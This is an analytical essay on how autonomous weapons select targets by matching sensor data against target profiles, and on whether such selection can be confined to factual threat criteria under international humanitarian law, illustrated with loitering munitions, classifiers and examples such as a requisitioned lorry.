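# Confining autonomous weapons to factual threat criteria when they select targets

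## How an autonomous weapon selects a target

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. To engage a target is to use force against it. The United States Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the organisation that promotes and interprets the law of armed conflict, both use almost exactly these words. The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) compares the main definitions, which differ little, in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. States have debated such weapons for more than a decade under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and in November 2026 they gave their experts two more years, as Anews reported. The experts' working text of June 2026 describes systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target". None of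 these definitions requires artificial intelligence. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy brought into service in 1980, searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires on them with no operator input during the engagement.

An autonomous weapon selects a target by comparing what its sensors detect with a target profile, a stored description that people supplied beforehand. The question is whether that comparison can be confined to facts about a military threat. A factual threat criterion is a condition for attack that someone can check against an object's observable properties or behaviour, such as "emits in the manner of a known air-defence radar". An evaluative judgement, such as whether a bridge matters enough to the enemy's campaign to justify destroying it, depends on facts but also on weighing values or applying a contested legal or political standard.

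No treaty uses the phrase "factual threat criteria". The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* points out that international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, does not explicitly refer to autonomous weapons. Its general rules still apply to them, and some treaties deal with mines. The phrase therefore describes a goal a designer or commander might set, and no court applies it as a test.

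### One engagement, step by step

Take a weapon meant to destroy air-defence radars, and let it be a loitering munition: a small aircraft with a warhead, which circles over an area until it finds something to dive on. (The Israeli Harpy is the standard example.)

People first choose a category of target. In NATO forces, they do this through a long staff procedure. The alliance's political council decides which sets of targets planners may consider, intelligence staff then describe and check the candidates, and reviewers assess whether attacking each one would be lawful. This procedure narrows the choice to one object at one place for an ordinary air strike, but only to a category such as "air-defence radars of these types" for an autonomous weapon.

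The category then has to be turned into something a sensor can detect. According to the ICRC, a target profile typically contains the shape, infrared or radar signature, speed and direction of a type of military vehicle, and sensors measure things such as heat, light, movement, weight and sound. If the target is a radar, the profile might contain the frequency and rhythm of its pulses. No sensor measures whether a radar belongs to the enemy's air defences, so the profile instead contains measurable features that such radars usually have.

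Next, someone sets how close a match must be to count (the threshold), and where and for how long the weapon may search on this particular release. Someone then activates the weapon. After activation, it needs no further human input to select and engage a target, although on many systems a supervisor can still call off the attack.

The munition now flies to its area and scans for emissions. It compares each one with the stored profile and dives when one matches closely enough. If several match, it may also have to rank them. In the staff procedure, people validate a target and then, in a separate step just before the attack, positively identify it. Sari points out that here a positive match serves as validation, identification and approval together.

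The user therefore does not know in advance which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when or where it will happen. Suppose a commander releases the munition at noon with a particular radar in mind, one that a patrol saw the day before. The commander has approved only a target description, an area and a period, so the weapon will strike whichever matching emitter it finds, including one that drove into the area at half past twelve and parked next to a clinic.

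The weapon's choice of targets therefore depends heavily on the target profile. The ICRC divides the weapon's performance into four parts: whether the profile fits the legal definition of a target, whether the sensor picks up the information the profile requires, whether the software triggers the strike reliably, and whether the strike lands where it should. Engineers can test the sensor, software and aim on a range. But even if all three are flawless, the weapon will hit the wrong things if people defined the profile badly, and a range test that uses the same profile to measure success will not reveal the mistake.

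People disagree about how much of this sequence counts as "selection". If the term includes people's choice of a category, no weapon selects targets entirely by itself. A narrower definition covers only the machine's search for an instance of that category, so selection is fully automatic, but only because the human part is excluded. In 2018 the United Kingdom took an even stricter position, suggesting that a system like Phalanx detects targets using parameters its controller has specified but cannot both detect and select them through its own reasoning. Sari thinks it is better to look at how the operator and the system divide the work. That seems right for the question of criteria, because people write the description and the machine applies it, and either step can go wrong.

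### Signature libraries and trained classifiers

A target profile can be a fixed signature library, which is a list of known measurements. The munition in the example would carry a list of hostile radar types with the recorded emissions of each. An analyst can read the list, remove an entry and, after an attack, work out which entry produced the match. A library can still fail if an entry is out of date or if a civilian transmitter resembles a military one too closely for the receiver to tell them apart.

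The alternative is a trained classifier, a program that assigns what it senses to a category using a rule derived from examples. People collect many images and label each one with a category such as "tank", "truck" or "not a target". Training then repeatedly adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as often as possible. Nobody writes down what distinguishes a tank from other objects. The resulting rule is spread across those numbers, so no analyst can read it the way they could read a list of radars.

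Drones in Ukraine carry classifiers of this kind. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a drone from the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law whose onboard computer runs a neural network (a common type of classifier) trained on hours of combat footage. It recognises vehicles, light-armoured vehicles, tanks and flying objects. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes the technology as a computing system that compares camera images with examples uploaded earlier and does not "understand" the situation as an operator does. This is adequate as a simple description, but a neural network normally stores numbers learned from the example images during training, not the images themselves.

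A trained classifier usually returns a category and a score, often a number between 0 and 1. A match counts as a target if its score is above the threshold. The classifier can err by scoring something that is not a target above the threshold (a false positive) or a real target below it (a miss).

In a hypothetical case, a drone passes over ten tanks and ten tractors. With the threshold at 0.9, it flags six tanks and no tractors, so it has four misses and no false positives. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 makes it flag nine tanks and two tractors, so it has one miss and two false positives. As long as some tractors score higher than some tanks, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error, and someone has to decide which is worse.

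A score of 0.95 measures how strongly an image resembles what the classifier learned to classify as a tank. Without further testing, it can't be read as a 95 per cent chance that the object is a tank, and it is certainly not a 95 per cent chance that attacking it would be lawful. Similarly, a "false positive" is false only according to the labels, which may be wrong. If the people who prepared the training images labelled every lorry a military truck, a strike on a bread van will be recorded as a success in the test results.

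### Systems that look similar

The same classifier can also be part of a decision-support system, which is software that recommends targets to people but does not itself apply force. The US military's Project Maven runs image recognition over drone video and satellite pictures and marks objects for analysts to look at. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-references telephone, imagery and location data to generate suggested targets. With both systems, a person makes at least one decision between the output and a strike, though Sari concedes that this decision can be little more than confirmation.

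Missiles fired at a preselected target also differ from autonomous weapons. Some fly to coordinates. Others carry a seeker, such as the anti-radiation missile, which homes on the emissions of a radar that the operator has already picked out. The seeker improves the missile's aim but does not select the target. The CCW working text of June 2026 therefore excludes any system for which the people behind the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". Sari notes that such a missile starts to become an autonomous weapon if the operator widens the release settings so that the seeker can home on any radar of a given class within a search area. This can happen without any change to the hardware.

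The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, since the victim sets them off and no person intervenes. But according to Sari, CCW delegations widely treat mines as outside the definition, partly because a separate protocol already covers them. He adds that a mine typically applies no discriminating criteria and merely reacts. On either view, a pressure mine is an extreme example of how a criterion can be factual without being about a threat, because it responds to weight, which a school bus also has.

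A weapon at the opposite extreme would carry out the whole staff procedure by itself, including legal review. Sari considers this unrealistic for now, since no headquarters has automated the full sequence, even with far more computing power. People often cite the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which a UN panel linked to attacks on retreating forces in Libya in 2020 and credited with a "fire, forget and find" capability. Even if the panel's account is accurate, it does not establish that the munition did more than find and strike.

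### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The ICRC paper, first published in October 2025, reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships, and mostly where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. Many of the weapons are fixed in place. A human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene, but mines are an exception. Very few civilian objects approach a warship at the speed of a missile, so even a crude target profile separates threats from everything else fairly well.

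The same paper describes a drift away from these conditions, towards more types of target, more kinds of surroundings and offensive weapons such as loitering munitions. In September 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reported that a Swedish drone had chosen and struck a target itself while relying on a map that people had drawn. The drift is easiest to see in Ukraine, though it is hard to establish exactly what the drones there do on their own.

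Much autonomous targeting is lock-on. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) explains that a drone with machine vision can store the image of a target and follow it as it moves, which Ukraine wanted because Russian jamming kept cutting drones off from their pilots. In a test outside Kyiv that NPR watched, a pilot steered the drone, chose a target on his monitor, and let go of the stick after a red flash showed that the drone had locked on. The drone then flew itself to the target. The technology takes over for about the last 500 metres. The target in the test was a dilapidated car driven by a company employee, and it was a target only because the pilot chose it. Since a person picked the target, the drone is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition.

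The Hornet is a loitering munition made by Perennial Autonomy, with a range of more than 200 kilometres. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a single defence source for that number, which covers three months, and describes an optical system for "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets". According to *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), the weapons expert Nick Brown told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area over 100 miles away, and that AI directs them onto Russian military targets as they find them. Brown said the system had trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. If these accounts are complete, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon that uses a trained classifier as its target profile.

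Other accounts describe a person's involvement in the Hornet's targeting. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet relaying the German newspaper *BILD*, reports that the Hornet highlights objects and an operator approves the target. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* relays an interview in which a former drone operator lists the Hornet among the drones with lock-on, which is useful when a steep dive breaks the satellite link. RSIS (2026), a Singapore institute, calls the guidance of drones in this class semi-autonomous. A researcher quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* considers AI's precise role in the drone unclear.

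These accounts may all be accurate, for different missions or different months. On a cautious reading, the Hornet can probably find and strike a target alone, and nobody outside the programme can say how many of its strikes went ahead without a person's approval. Ukrainian military officials say that people still decide on lethal force, as Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* (2026) reports, while developers warn that autonomous weapons are coming closer.

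More is known about the targets. The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* lists cargo trucks, fuel tankers, railway wagons and vessels, up to 150 miles behind the front. These can be harder to identify as military than missiles and warships. An anti-ship missile in flight is clearly military to any observer, but a fuel tanker heading to an army depot can look exactly like one heading to a petrol station.

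## Which targeting judgements are factual, and which are legal or political

A drone's camera can't record where a fuel tanker is heading. An intelligence officer might know that it was going to an army depot, but a commander would still have to decide whether destroying this one tanker would bring a large and direct enough military advantage to make it a lawful target. Anyone who wants to confine a weapon to facts must separate what its sensors can detect from facts that depend on other intelligence, and both from legal judgements.

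### Observed facts, inferred facts and evaluative judgements

An observed fact is one that an instrument can measure more or less directly, such as that an emitter's pulses have a particular waveform. An inferred fact is one for which the measurements are only evidence, such as that a driver speeding towards a checkpoint intends to attack it. The driver's intention is a matter of fact, but the soldiers can see only the speed and the failure to brake. An evaluative judgement, such as the one about the bridge, needs a standard as well as facts. For objects, the IHL standard is that the object contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and that its destruction offers a "definite military advantage".

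One way to sort judgements is to ask what would settle a disagreement. If two analysts disagree about a waveform, a better receiver will settle it. If they disagree about the driver, more evidence, such as his phone messages, would settle it, even if nobody can get that evidence in the four seconds available. But two officers who disagree about the bridge may agree on how much traffic it carries, how quickly the enemy could build another crossing, and how likely the enemy's offensive is. If one still thinks that a day's delay is a definite advantage and the other thinks that the offensive is too speculative for the delay to count, no further measurement will settle their disagreement.

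The distinction is less clear in practice. Much of a judgement about "military advantage" is prediction, which belongs with the inferred facts, and only the rest is evaluative. A legal judgement is not necessarily evaluative either. It is a legal conclusion that an enemy warship at sea is a lawful target, but hardly anyone disputes it, and an officer can normally reach it by recognising the ship. It is more useful to ask how much evaluation each target still requires once all the facts are known.

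### Terms that describe and evaluate at once

Few legal categories clearly separate facts from values. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained part of the reason in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether the rule covers a child's electric toy car. General terms have a core of certain cases surrounded by doubtful ones, a feature Hart called "open texture". He argued that people who write rules can't foresee every combination of facts, and so haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Whoever applies the rule to the toy car has to choose between a quiet park and the child's enjoyment, because the meaning of "vehicle" doesn't settle the question.

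"Military vehicle" has open texture too. A tank is in the core, while a civilian lorry that an army has hired to carry blankets is a doubtful case. Hart's critic Lon Fuller thought even the core was less secure than that. Replying in 1958 to an earlier version of the park example, he imagined local patriots who want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle on any description, but whether the rule forbids it depends on what the rule is for. The same problem arises when a classifier trained to recognise tanks is shown one on a plinth in a town square. Recognising the tank correctly leads it to select a monument, and improving its accuracy makes this mistake more likely.

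Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates. Bernard Williams made this usage standard in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Calling a punishment "cruel", for example, conveys something about the suffering it causes and also condemns it. "Threat" often works the same way. Calling a man with a rifle a threat describes what he might do and usually offers a reason for using force against him.

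Philosophers disagree about whether the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept can be separated. R. M. Hare thought the descriptive part could be stated in neutral words and the evaluation then added. John McDowell argued in 1981 that this may fail, because the things people call cruel need not share any feature that someone could identify without understanding the evaluative concern behind the word. If Hare is right about "threat", a committee can write down the descriptive part and give it to a machine. If McDowell is right, a neutral description may fit every past case and still be wrong about the next one, and so may a classifier trained on the past cases. Each may be right about only part of "threat", because some parts of the concept are much easier to describe neutrally than others.

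### What makes something a threat

Capability is the harm a thing could do if someone used it as a weapon. Engineers can often state it in neutral terms, such as the weight of a warhead or the range at which a radar can guide a missile. Capability alone is a poor criterion, because airliners and lorries full of fertiliser could also kill many people.

Intent is an inferred fact, and a person's legal status can depend on it. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection from attack if he steals them to make money, but if he does it to help the other side, he is participating directly in hostilities, and soldiers may attack him for as long as he does so. A camera would record the same theft in either case. By contrast, a missile's course normally makes the intent of whoever fired it obvious.

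Opportunity is whether the capability can take effect in the circumstances. This depends mostly on distance, speed and line of sight. How soon the harm must be is harder to determine. Bode and Huelss (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, discuss imminence as one of the legal standards under strain since states began to justify their use of armed drones with competing readings of the law. They are discussing the law on when a state may resort to force at all, which is separate from IHL. Still, a designer who defines "imminent" as "within thirty seconds" has taken a position on a similarly disputed word.

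Whether something is a threat depends partly on whom it endangers, which isn't a property of the thing by itself. Suchman (2016), in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, cites a remark by Mark Gubrud, another participant in the debate on autonomous weapons, that being a target is an attribute of the weapon or the people who control it, not of the object they aim at. Being a threat is similar. Ukraine and Russia have both used Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence batteries, and a battery that endangers one side's pilots protects the other's. A receiver can identify the type of radar, but someone has to tell the weapon that this one is hostile. Someone also has to decide whether to count only danger to the soldiers nearby or also danger to allies, civilians or a friendly government, and that can be a political decision.

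Threat is also not the test that IHL applies, so a threat criterion can narrow the set of lawful targets but can't replace the legal test. An enemy soldier asleep in barracks is normally a lawful target, but a weapon confined to immediate threats would not attack him because he endangers nobody at that moment. If the weapon's designers understood "threat" more broadly, it might attack a civilian engineer whose missile designs may endanger thousands of people, even though on the usual view the law protects her.

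### The argument for confinement

The case for confining a weapon to factual criteria has three premises:

1. Some signs of military threat are observable without any evaluation.
2. A weapon can act on those signs alone.
3. Selecting targets on those signs makes no contested judgement.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) defends the claim that such signs are observable. It replies to critics who say that autonomous weapons can't comply with the principle of distinction, the IHL rule that attacks may target only combatants and military objectives. It argues that in wars between regular armed forces, telling lawful from unlawful targets among equipment is largely a matter of recognising objects, such as a tank or a jet fighter. Weapons already do this from radio emissions, the radar image of an armoured vehicle, or an aircraft's speed and heading. With soldiers, the machine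 would have to match clothing to an enemy uniform. Where fighters wear no uniform, it could check whether a person has a weapon and is directing it at friendly troops or at people the law protects.

The law makes some of these judgements easier by attaching consequences to outward signs. Combatants must distinguish themselves from civilians when they attack, and a soldier who wants to surrender must express that intention clearly. These rules don't require the other side to read minds, which critics rightly say machines can't do.

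Even recognising an object involves an inference, however, such as identifying a radar's type from its pulses. The inference is safe for a missile, since almost nothing else behaves like one. It is much less safe for an ammunition depot, which *Bombs, Bots* also lists as an object to recognise, because a depot may look like any other warehouse from the air. *Bombs, Bots* acknowledges that an anti-tank weapon might strike civilian construction machinery, and that lookouts, people who direct mortar fire by phone and people who lay roadside bombs can be hard to detect even when they are participating directly in hostilities. It suggests that a conservative program would treat such people as civilians until it had conclusive evidence. This seems right, but the weapon would then pass over many lawful targets. The premise holds for a limited set of signs, which covers only part of what armed forces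 want to attack.

In *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction*, Winter (2020) argues that machines may now surpass people at observing and recognising things, but remain far more limited in exercising judgement based on an awareness of the situation. Because distinction requires both abilities, Winter concludes that using autonomous weapons with the technology of the time would be unlawful.

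Winter's conclusion follows only if the weapon's use requires judgement at the moment of attack. If recognition is enough for some targets, the same distinction between recognition and judgement supports confining weapons to factual criteria for those targets. The conclusion is also about the technology of 2020, so better machines could in principle overturn it.

Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied people's interactions with machines for decades, raises an objection that depends less on the date. She argues that a military rule always has to be interpreted in the particular situation, and that those who write it rely on soldiers to do so, which is why a vague order can work well. A machine's designers have to specify in advance the conditions under which it should act, and the law provides no such specification for civilians. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty with the main rules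 on whom and what armed forces may attack, essentially defines a civilian as someone who isn't a combatant, and nobody can turn that definition into a pattern for a camera to detect.

Suchman anticipated the objection that a trained classifier avoids this difficulty because it learns from examples and nobody has to write the definition. She answered that learning systems still need data in specified formats, whereas combat is open-ended. That answer is weaker than it was in 2016, because current models accept images, sound and ordinary language together and can describe an ambiguous scene in some detail. Her statement that there was no evidence of progress on situational awareness would need new support today.

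Another part of Suchman's argument has lasted better. She takes it from the computer scientist David Parnas, who criticised the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. A program may carry out its specification perfectly in a situation for which the specification is wrong. Engineers can use simulations to test whether a program carries out its specification, but to find out whether the specification suits real situations, they need repeated trials in realistic conditions or experience of the system in use. Suchman thinks that neither is possible for complex weapons with deadly consequences. This seems too pessimistic about ship defences, which navies have operated for decades. It is more persuasive about a weapon that hunts vehicles on land, where the enemy will study what the weapon responds to and change how its vehicles look and move.

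Suchman excludes from her argument defensive weapons that react to an unambiguous signal from an uncrewed device posing an imminent threat, so she and *Bombs, Bots* do not disagree about a gun that shoots down missiles. They disagree about a tank, because Suchman counts vehicles with people inside as human targets, while for *Bombs, Bots* recognising the tank is most of the task. Better cameras would not resolve this, because both sides could accept that the machine recognises the tank every time and still disagree about what else it has to notice, such as a crew trying to surrender.

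Confining a weapon to factual threat criteria alone is therefore a limitation as well as a safeguard. A weapon that responds only to a radar's waveform can't be influenced by prejudice about the people who live nearby, but it also can't detect a clinic next to the radar.

### Whether the judgement disappears or moves

The least secure claim is that selecting targets on factual signs requires no contested judgement. In a passage Suchman quotes, Susan Schuppli describes "signature strikes", in which people used data analysis to establish what "terrorist" behaviour typically looked like and then matched potential targets to that pattern. Each element of such a pattern could be observable, such as who travelled in a convoy or visited a certain house. But whoever compiled the pattern had made the contested judgement that these elements together mark someone as a person to kill, before anyone was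 matched to it.

The same is true, though less strikingly, of any target profile, because people choose its features and set its threshold. Even when the machine makes only factual comparisons, the process as a whole may not be factual.

The ICRC argues that the difficulty lies in the legal definitions themselves, because classifying an object as a military objective or a person as a combatant requires "context-specific and values-based assessments" that cannot be entirely reduced to a quantitative formula. It accepts that the military contribution of a tank, a warship or a military radar varies less with context than that of a requisitioned lorry. Its statement rules out a formula for the whole legal category, but leaves open whether one could safely identify some of its members.

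The international lawyer Ioannis Kalpouzos raises a more radical objection. In *Double Elevation* (2020), he argues that lawyers assist the mechanisation of war when they treat law as logic that can be reduced to an algorithm. He thinks they spend too much effort asking whether a given weapon is compatible with a given rule, and too little asking what sort of thing the law is. He wants a law of war that has room for subjectivity, emotion and imagination, "a law that cannot be coded". Part of his reason is that the law of war assumes that soldiers keep an individual sense of humanity when they act for the collective, and that individual criminal liability makes no sense without this assumption.

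Kalpouzos thinks that hoping machines will spare us human panic and revenge in war weakens responsibility for judgement. He calls this hope an "elevation above oneself", in which people see humanity as the cause of inhumanity and look to machines for improvement. His argument is partly about what law ought to become, so showing that a weapon hits only missiles wouldn't refute it. But the argument gives little reason to object to that weapon, because a human gunner with a few seconds to stop a missile has no use for imagination or mercy. They matter much more when the target is a person who is young, confused and perhaps about to drop his rifle.

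Defenders of confinement can grant much of this and reply that the machine only has to apply categories that people have already judged. People decide that the enemy's air-defence radars are lawful targets, and the machine finds them. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* gives this reply a legal and philosophical basis. It argues that only an agent can carry out an attack, and that an autonomous weapon isn't an agent. After release the weapon merely "executes processes", much as a shell follows its trajectory. On this view, a weapon's inability to weigh values isn't a defect, because that is a task for people.

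The article illustrates the division of work with a hypothetical attack on an enemy command centre in a city. The commander can bomb the building or send in an armed drone. The bomb would kill everyone inside, including the five to ten civilians who usually work there. The drone recognises uniforms very reliably and weapons less so. It may mistake a mop for a rifle, or a telephone receiver for a pistol, and the commander expects it to kill three to five civilians. "Is carrying a weapon" is a purely factual criterion, even though the drone sometimes applies it wrongly. Before releasing the weapon, the commander makes the evaluative judgement of whether destroying the command centre justifies the expected civilian deaths. The article concludes that, in this example, the law would require the commander to choose the drone over the bomb.

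So confinement moves the judgement to the people who write the profile and release the weapon. That can be an improvement, because people writing a profile at headquarters have time and legal advice, and can leave a record that others can challenge. A frightened young soldier at a checkpoint has none of these, but unlike them he can see the car he is making a decision about.

Hart's problem is more severe for weapons than for judges. A judge faced with a toy car in the park can recognise that the rule-makers never thought about toy cars, and then make the choice they left open. In an unforeseen case, a weapon will usually return a match or no match, just as it does in a familiar one. Designers can add a test for unfamiliar inputs, and a cautious designer would program the weapon to hold fire when the test flags one. But the test also relies on measurements, so it would not flag the tank on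 the plinth, which looks entirely familiar and is unusual only in its purpose.

The reply also assumes that the categories stay as people judged them. Bode and Huelss give a reason to doubt this, arguing that standards of appropriate force grow partly out of practice, including the development and use of weapons, without any government formally agreeing to them. After armed drones became available, they write, some states came to regard targeted killing as acceptable, a significant departure from earlier understandings. People selected those drones' targets, so this is only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons. If the same thing happened with target profiles, armed forces might gradually come to define a threat as whatever their profiles can detect.

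### Five targets

How well the argument for confinement works depends heavily on the target. Here are the parts of a threat for five possible ones:

| Target | Capability | Intent | Opportunity | Whom it endangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile | Warhead and speed | Clear from its course | Seconds from impact | The ship ahead of it |
| Emitting air-defence radar | Helps missiles find aircraft | Inferred from who operates it | Depends on aircraft in range | The other side's aircrew |
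| Armed man at a checkpoint | Visible rifle | Unclear unless he aims or fires | Within range | The soldiers, or nobody |
| Broadcasting tower | May relay military signals | Depends on its users | No direct harm | Nobody directly |
| Financier | Money | Perhaps known from intelligence | Only through other people | Nobody directly |

All three premises hold about as well for the missile as they ever will. Radar measures its speed and course, few civilian objects resemble it, and nobody is on board. Hardly anyone contests the remaining evaluative judgement, that a ship's crew may defend themselves. The gun can still make mistakes, but almost all of them will be about what the object is.

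A radar's waveform is an observed fact, and its type can usually be safely inferred from a library of known signals. Establishing that the radar belongs to the enemy requires further information, perhaps intelligence about who controls the area. The weapon can then select the radar on factual grounds. It cannot judge whether destroying the radar is worth the harm to whatever is nearby, so the argument for confining it to factual criteria works only if the people releasing it have settled that question beforehand, for example by restricting the search to an area they know to be empty of civilians.

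The armed man is a much harder case. His rifle is observable, but *Bombs, Bots* notes that civilians in failed states and civil wars may need to carry arms. It therefore looks for a further sign, such as the man directing his weapon at friendly troops. Even this is partly an inference, since he may be swinging the rifle off his shoulder to put it down. The designer could instead require the weapon to wait until he fires. A machine has no life to lose, so it can wait longer than a soldier can, which is an advantage of using one. But if soldiers are standing beside it, they bear the risk of the delay, and someone has to decide how much of that risk they should accept to avoid killing a man who was no danger to them.

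Whether a broadcasting tower is a lawful target is only partly a factual question. NATO bombed the Serbian state television building in Belgrade in April 1999, and justified this partly by the broadcaster's role in military communications and partly by its propaganda. A committee that reviewed the bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal reported in 2000 that a role in military communications could make the building a lawful target, but that the legality of attacking it for propaganda alone was doubtful. Whether a transmitter carries military messages is a matter of fact, although often a secret one. Sensors cannot determine whether propaganda contributes to military action in the sense the law requires, because that is a contested question of law and policy. A weapon could still select towers by a purely factual profile, such as "steel mast more than 100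 metres high", but whoever wrote that profile would have implicitly taken a side in the dispute.

Killing a man who finances an armed group may harm the group more than killing any of its riflemen, but nothing about him looks like a threat. Whether he transferred money is a factual question. Whether paying for a war makes a civilian a lawful target is a legal one that depends on how directly his conduct must contribute to the fighting, and governments have at times taken a broad view. In 2009 staff of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee reported that American forces in Afghanistan had put about fifty drug traffickers with links to the Taliban on their list of people to kill or capture. A drone given such a man's photograph as its target profile would have a criterion as easy to check as a radar's waveform. (Some would say that the drone was then not an autonomous weapon, since people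 had chosen the specific man.) The criterion would be factual but unrelated to any observable threat, and whoever supplied the photograph would have decided that financing the Taliban was reason enough to kill him.

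## What distinction requires when the target is an object

Anyone writing a target profile for objects has to start from the principle of distinction, because IHL does not use threat as its test for lawful targets. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 52 defines civilian objects as all objects that are not military objectives, so even a derelict factory or an empty hillside is a civilian object until it meets the definition of a military objective.

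The Protocol binds only the states that have joined it, and *Sources, Scope and Application of the Law on Legitimate Targets* lists the United States, Israel, Iran, Pakistan and Turkey among those that have not. Much of it still binds them as customary law, which arises from the general practice of states. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called distinction an "intransgressible" principle of customary law. *Military objectives*, a guide from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, says that treaties on civil wars use the same definition of a military objective and that some states outside the Protocol accept that definition as custom. Most governments therefore share a definition, though they do not always interpret it the same way.

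Article 51(4) bans three kinds of indiscriminate attack. In the first, the attacker does not aim at a specific military objective, for example when he fires rockets into a town because enemy soldiers are somewhere inside it. The second uses a weapon that nobody can aim at a specific objective, such as the German V-2 rocket of 1944, which could miss by several kilometres. The third uses a weapon, such as an infectious disease, whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires.

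The ICRC gives two examples of how a commander could break this rule with an autonomous weapon that is lawful in itself. He might activate it against a type of enemy troop carrier although he could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. Or he might activate it without knowing what else could trigger it. Lawyers disagree about whether "attack" in this rule means the whole operation or each strike. The ICRC considers each engagement a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon.

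### Nature, location, purpose and use

An object must satisfy both parts of the definition in Article 52(2). It must make "an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The 1949 Geneva Conventions used the term "military objective" without defining it, and the first binding definition came with the Protocol in 1977, as *Legitimate Military Objectives* explains.

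An object qualifies by nature if it is military in its inherent character, like a self-propelled howitzer. Sensors can check most of what matters, because the barrel, turret and tracks have a distinctive shape, the engine gives off heat, and radar can track the shells back to the gun. As with the air-defence radar, someone still has to tell the weapon that the howitzer belongs to the enemy.

The ICRC's example for location is a hill. A weapon can check its position against the hill's coordinates, and software can work out from a terrain map which roads the hill overlooks. Whether those roads matter depends on where the two armies intend to go next. A hill also has no signature that distinguishes it from the hills around it, so a person has to select it based on a plan.

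An object's "purpose" means its intended future use, and the ICRC's example is a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. A drone can measure how far the enemy column is from the bridge and how fast it is moving, and a map may show that the road leads nowhere else. But the column may have orders to halt in the village on the near bank. The ICRC points out that judging an object by its purpose requires someone to establish the enemy's intentions, and that the cues are too varied and too dependent on context to standardise in a target profile.

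"Use" refers to an object's current function. A hotel is a military objective by use while it houses troops, if attacking it would also bring a definite military advantage. A camera can record uniformed men going in and army vehicles parked outside, but the scene would look much the same if a group of officers had only stopped for lunch. The building also looks the same after the troops leave, when it is no longer a military objective by use.

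The second part of the definition, military advantage, is even harder for a sensor to assess. Two identical railway wagons might be loaded with shells, one heading to the front and the other stranded behind a collapsed tunnel. Destroying the first clearly brings an advantage. Destroying the second may not, depending on how soon the enemy can clear the tunnel and whether the shells will still be useful by then. The word "definite" excludes a hypothetical advantage but sets no threshold for how likely or how large the advantage must be.

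Commanders rarely argue about military advantage when the target is a weapon. The US Department of Defense's manual on the law of war treats military equipment and bases as military objectives categorically, so an American officer need not justify the advantage of destroying each tank. Objects that are military by nature are attractive for automation largely because people have, in effect, evaluated the whole class once. But the requirement that destroying an object offer a military advantage "at the time" applies to tanks as well.

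### The requisitioned lorry

The ICRC illustrates the problem of changing status with a civilian vehicle that an army temporarily requisitions to take soldiers to the front. Suppose the army takes a baker's lorry at six in the morning, uses it to carry soldiers to the front between seven and nine, and returns it at noon. On the ICRC's account, the lorry contributes to military action only while the army uses it in this way, and destroying it at any other time is unlikely to bring any advantage. The lorry is therefore a lawful target at eight but not at one, when it is delivering bread, even though it looks the same from the air.

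The lorry's status is less clear in the hours in between. At half past nine it is empty, but if the army intends to use it to fetch another thirty soldiers, a lawyer could argue that it is a military objective by purpose. If the army has assigned it to bring back the wounded, the rules on medical transport may protect it. The lorry's legal status can therefore change several times in a morning, depending on what it is carrying and how the army plans to use it next.

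Better sensing would help somewhat. A drone that watched the soldiers climb in at seven and followed the lorry continuously would have good evidence of the lorry's status at eight. A weapon that first detects the lorry at eight has only an image, a position and a direction of travel. Its designer could add a condition such as "within ten kilometres of the front and heading towards it". That would exclude most of the baker's deliveries but still match a lorry that a charity had sent to evacuate a village.

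In a separate ICRC example, civilians fleeing in trucks could easily trigger a weapon meant to strike similarly shaped utility trucks that enemy soldiers have repurposed. The weapon would then hit the wrong vehicle. A more detailed profile might prevent this if the trucks differ slightly, but no amount of detail about appearance would prevent a strike on the baker's lorry at the wrong time, because the lorry looks the same at eight o'clock as at one o'clock.

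Neither problem is rare. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Russia and Ukraine have both used civilian vehicles for supply, medical evacuation and assaults because they lacked military ones, and an army that does this regularly is obliged to mark the vehicles. Markings would help a classifier, but an army has reason not to add them when its enemy hunts vehicles with drones. The markings may also remain after a vehicle goes back to its civilian owner.

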